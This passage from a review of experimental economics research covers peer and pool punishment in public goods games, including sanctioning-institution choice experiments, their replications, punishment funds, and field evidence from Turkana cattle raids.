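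Each punisher in this experiment paid the full cost, so punishing together saved nothing, unlike in the model. Players who preferred to punish alongside someone else were slightly more likely than other punishers to say that they did not want to earn less than the other punisher or let that person down. In a follow-up with 381 of the participants, Molleman and colleagues found that free-riders were as willing to punish as conditional contributors, which agrees with the results from Nottingham.

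People may also leave punishment to whoever can do it most cheaply. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) studied groups of four that re-formed at random after each of 30 rounds. One member could steal half of the others' money, and any one of the victims could pay to recover all of it. Without talking to each other, the victims left this to the one who could do it most cheaply, even when that person lost money by it. Most of the models give all punishers the same costs, so this kind of coordination cannot arise in them.

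### Punishing those who do not punish

Boyd and Richerson, and later Fowler, assumed that punishers also fine people who fail to punish. Experiments give little support to this assumption for peer punishment. Kiyonari and Barclay (2008), in *Cooperation in social dilemmas*, let players reward and punish each other, and then respond to how others had used these options. Players supported those who had rewarded contributors, but they neither punished those who had failed to punish free-riders nor rewarded those who had punished free-riders.

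The theory requires players to punish second-order free-riders, but according to Mathew (2017), many people in experiments that allow second-order punishment use it against the punishers instead. *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004) also lists misdirected punishment among the reasons peer punishment usually brings little or no net gain in earnings.

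These findings do little to undermine Hauert and colleagues' voluntary game, because fines on non-punishers hardly mattered there. They are a bigger problem for Fowler's stability proof, which depends on such fines.

### Moving to groups with sanctions

In an experiment published in 2006 and described in Gürerk (2007), *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 participants, in seven groups of twelve, choose whether to play with punishment. At the start of each of 30 rounds, every player joined a community with sanctions or one without, then played a public goods game with everyone in their group who had made the same choice. In the community with sanctions, players could pay 1 unit to deduct 3 from another player or to give another player 1.

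Only 37 per cent of players chose the community with sanctions in the first round, and they earned less than those in the other community because they punished so heavily. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the community with sanctions earned more than free-riders in the other one. By the last round, 93 per cent of players had chosen sanctions. They contributed 19.4 of their 20 units on average, while the few who remained in the other community contributed nothing. When Gürerk later offered punishment and rewards separately, punishment alone worked as well as the two together, but contributions declined in the community that could only reward.

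Second-order free-riders earned more than punishers, as sceptics assume, but the gap shrank as free-riding disappeared. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned 98.7 per cent as much as those who did not. This supports Boyd and colleagues' model of competing groups, which relies on the gap being this small.

Of the newcomers, 63 per cent punished as soon as they arrived. Gürerk attributes this to conformity, or copying the majority, which Henrich and Boyd had proposed as a way to stabilise punishment when its cost is small. Most models leave conformity out and let players copy only successful players. But conformity protects punishers only where they are the majority, and on average only about 42 per cent of high contributors punished during the last 20 rounds.

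Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The results met all their criteria for a successful replication in five of the cities. In the last round, the share of players who chose sanctions ranged from 64 per cent in Oxford to 97 per cent in Zurich. In Oxford and Warsaw, players with sanctions did not earn significantly more than those without. Between 16 and 30 per cent of high contributors punished, depending on the city. Lo Iacono and colleagues put the share in the original experiment at 22 per cent, so they presumably counted punishers differently from Gürerk.

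Contributors and punishers in the experiment sorted themselves into the same community instead of mixing at random, which helped punishment get started. In the original study, players who first chose sanctions contributed 12.7 units on average, compared with 7.3 among those who avoided them.

### Peer fines or a fund

Two experiments tested Sigmund and colleagues' prediction that people will support a punishment fund only if it also fines those who do not pay into it. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, used fixed groups of five. Players could stay out for €0.40 or contribute €0.50 to a pot that grew by a factor of 3.1. A peer punisher paid €0.50 to fine one person €1. Players could also pay €0.50 in advance into a fund called the police, and each payment added €1 to every offender's fine. After ten rounds, the rules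 changed so that contributors who did not punish also faced fines.

In six groups with peer punishment alone, the change made no significant difference. In six groups with only a fund, few people paid into it at first, but most did after the change. In eight groups with both systems, a majority paid into the fund in 87.5 per cent of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost vanished. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the shift to the fund, because players with only peer punishment had just as much practice.

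A group of full contributors earns €1.05 per person per round without punishment, but only €0.55 if everyone also pays for the police fund, which is €0.15 more than they would get by staying out. In the groups with only a fund, earnings fell by about a third after the change. The experiment therefore supports the model's claim that people can end up with a stable fund that leaves them poorer.

In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) had 238 students in Vienna play 50 rounds in 18 groups of 12 to 14. Before every round, players chose between a game without punishment, one with peer punishment, one with a punishment fund, and staying out. Each contribution of 1 unit was tripled and went to the other players in the same game. Peer punishers paid 0.5 to impose a fine of 1, and fund members paid 0.5 in advance. In nine groups the fund fined only defectors,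 and in the other nine it also fined contributors who had not paid into it.

| | Fund fines defectors only | Fund also fines those who do not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Groups that did not settle | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Players in the fund game who paid into the fund | 5% | 99% |
| Decisions to contribute, across all games | 49% | 88% |
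| Players in the peer game who chose to punish | 12% | 9% |

The results confirm the prediction about funds but not the one about peer punishers, who were predicted to prevail when the fund fined only defectors. In Vienna the peer game was the most popular choice under that rule, but few of those who chose it punished. Contributors who did not punish outnumbered punishers by five to one and earned 4.6 units per round, against 4.1 for punishers. This is the second-order free-riding that the sceptics describe. A few punishers could still be enough to limit free-riding. In the groups where the fund also fined non-payers, peer punishers were even rarer, yet only 16 per cent of decisions in the peer game were to free-ride.

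Zhang and colleagues also recorded 2,850 changes of strategy, of which 71 per cent were to a strategy that had just earned more and 60 per cent were to the one that had earned the most. Players therefore copied successful strategies less reliably than under the strict copying rule, but far more reliably than under the very weak selection that favours punishers in Wang and colleagues' calculations. The design encouraged copying, though, because players saw what every strategy had earned and had only 15 seconds to choose.

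Unlike players in these two experiments, those in a 2014 experiment by Christian Hilbe and colleagues could decide whether the fund should fine non-payers. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2017) reports that they tended to choose the fund without these fines, especially at the beginning. A fund that needs such fines to survive may therefore have trouble attracting its first members.

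### Whom a fund should fine first

The fund in Sigmund and colleagues' model can fine any number of offenders, but a real police force can run out of money. Ozono and colleagues therefore compared funds with limited budgets in fixed groups of four. Players could contribute up to 20 tokens to the pot, which was multiplied by 1.6, and then pay up to 9 tokens into the fund. The fund took everything from the worst offender, then moved on to the next until its money ran out.

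In the first experiment, with 172 students, each token in the fund took one token from an offender. The four players could put at most 36 tokens in the fund. A lone free-rider among full contributors would have at least 44 tokens, so punishing that person could leave nothing for fining those who had not paid into the fund.

Players gave more support to funds that fined non-payers before defectors than to funds that fined defectors first or fined only defectors. The funds that fined non-payers first also produced the highest contributions. A fund that fined only non-payers received just as much support but did not produce high contributions, because players paid the fund to avoid its fines and had no reason to contribute to the pot. This result illustrates Boyd and Richerson's warning that punishment can enforce any behavior.

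In a second experiment, with 116 students, each token in the fund took three from offenders, and the order no longer mattered. Both funds that punished non-payers as well as defectors had enough money to fine everybody, and both achieved high contributions. The assumption that a fund can always afford its fines is therefore safe only when punishment is cheap.

Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, gave one player in each group control of a punishment fund that the others paid into. Some of these leaders punished both players who did not contribute to the public good and players who did not pay into the fund, and they achieved high contributions. Others punished only those who had not paid into the fund, and profited from it.

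Paying punishers can also undermine cooperation, which matters for models that reward them. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025), an experiment with 950 people, one player received $20 and either kept it or split it equally with a second player. A third player could take $5 or $10 from the first, and some third players earned a bonus for doing so. If punishers profit from every fine, the first player may expect to be fined even after sharing, and so have less reason to share.

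### Evidence outside the laboratory

Guala accepts that people pay to punish in experiments. But he finds that members of the small societies anthropologists have described mostly use less costly methods, such as gossip, ridicule and avoidance, or set up institutions that coordinate punishment and reduce its cost. If he is right, the cost of punishing, γ, is often close to zero in practice, and individual fines are a poor model of how real communities deal with free-riders.

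One reply to Guala is that people in many small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, pay to punish in economic games, as do young children. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* summarises this evidence, which suggests that the disposition to punish is widespread. But Guala's objection is about what people do when no experimenter has given them the option.

Simon Gächter argued that punishment should be expected to be rare wherever the threat of it works. Gürerk's participants punished less and less as contributions approached the maximum, so someone who saw only the last rounds would have concluded that punishment played little part. But punishment would also be rare in a community that cooperates for some other reason. Field evidence is therefore most useful when it shows what happens after someone free-rides.

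In 2011, Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd described 88 cattle raids by the Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa who have no central political authority. Raiding parties often had several hundred members, many of whom were neither relatives nor everyday companions, and warriors ran a serious risk of being killed. Some deserted or held back in battle, and their communities punished such men with beatings and fines.

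These raids are a counterexample to the view that punishment is unimportant in small societies, and they show punishment operating in groups far larger than those in most models. But the punishment was collective, and the community knew whom it was punishing. The case therefore supports Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model of coordinated punishment more than the basic game, in which anonymous individuals each decide whether to fine a stranger. It also fits the field research summarised in *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, which reports that people lower the cost of punishment by acting together.

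Balafoutas and colleagues found a fear of retaliation among strangers, which supports the same conclusion. The basic model has no retaliation, so it probably understates what a lone punisher risks outside the laboratory. Collective punishment lowers that risk, but a person who stays at home while others carry out a beating still avoids whatever risk remains.
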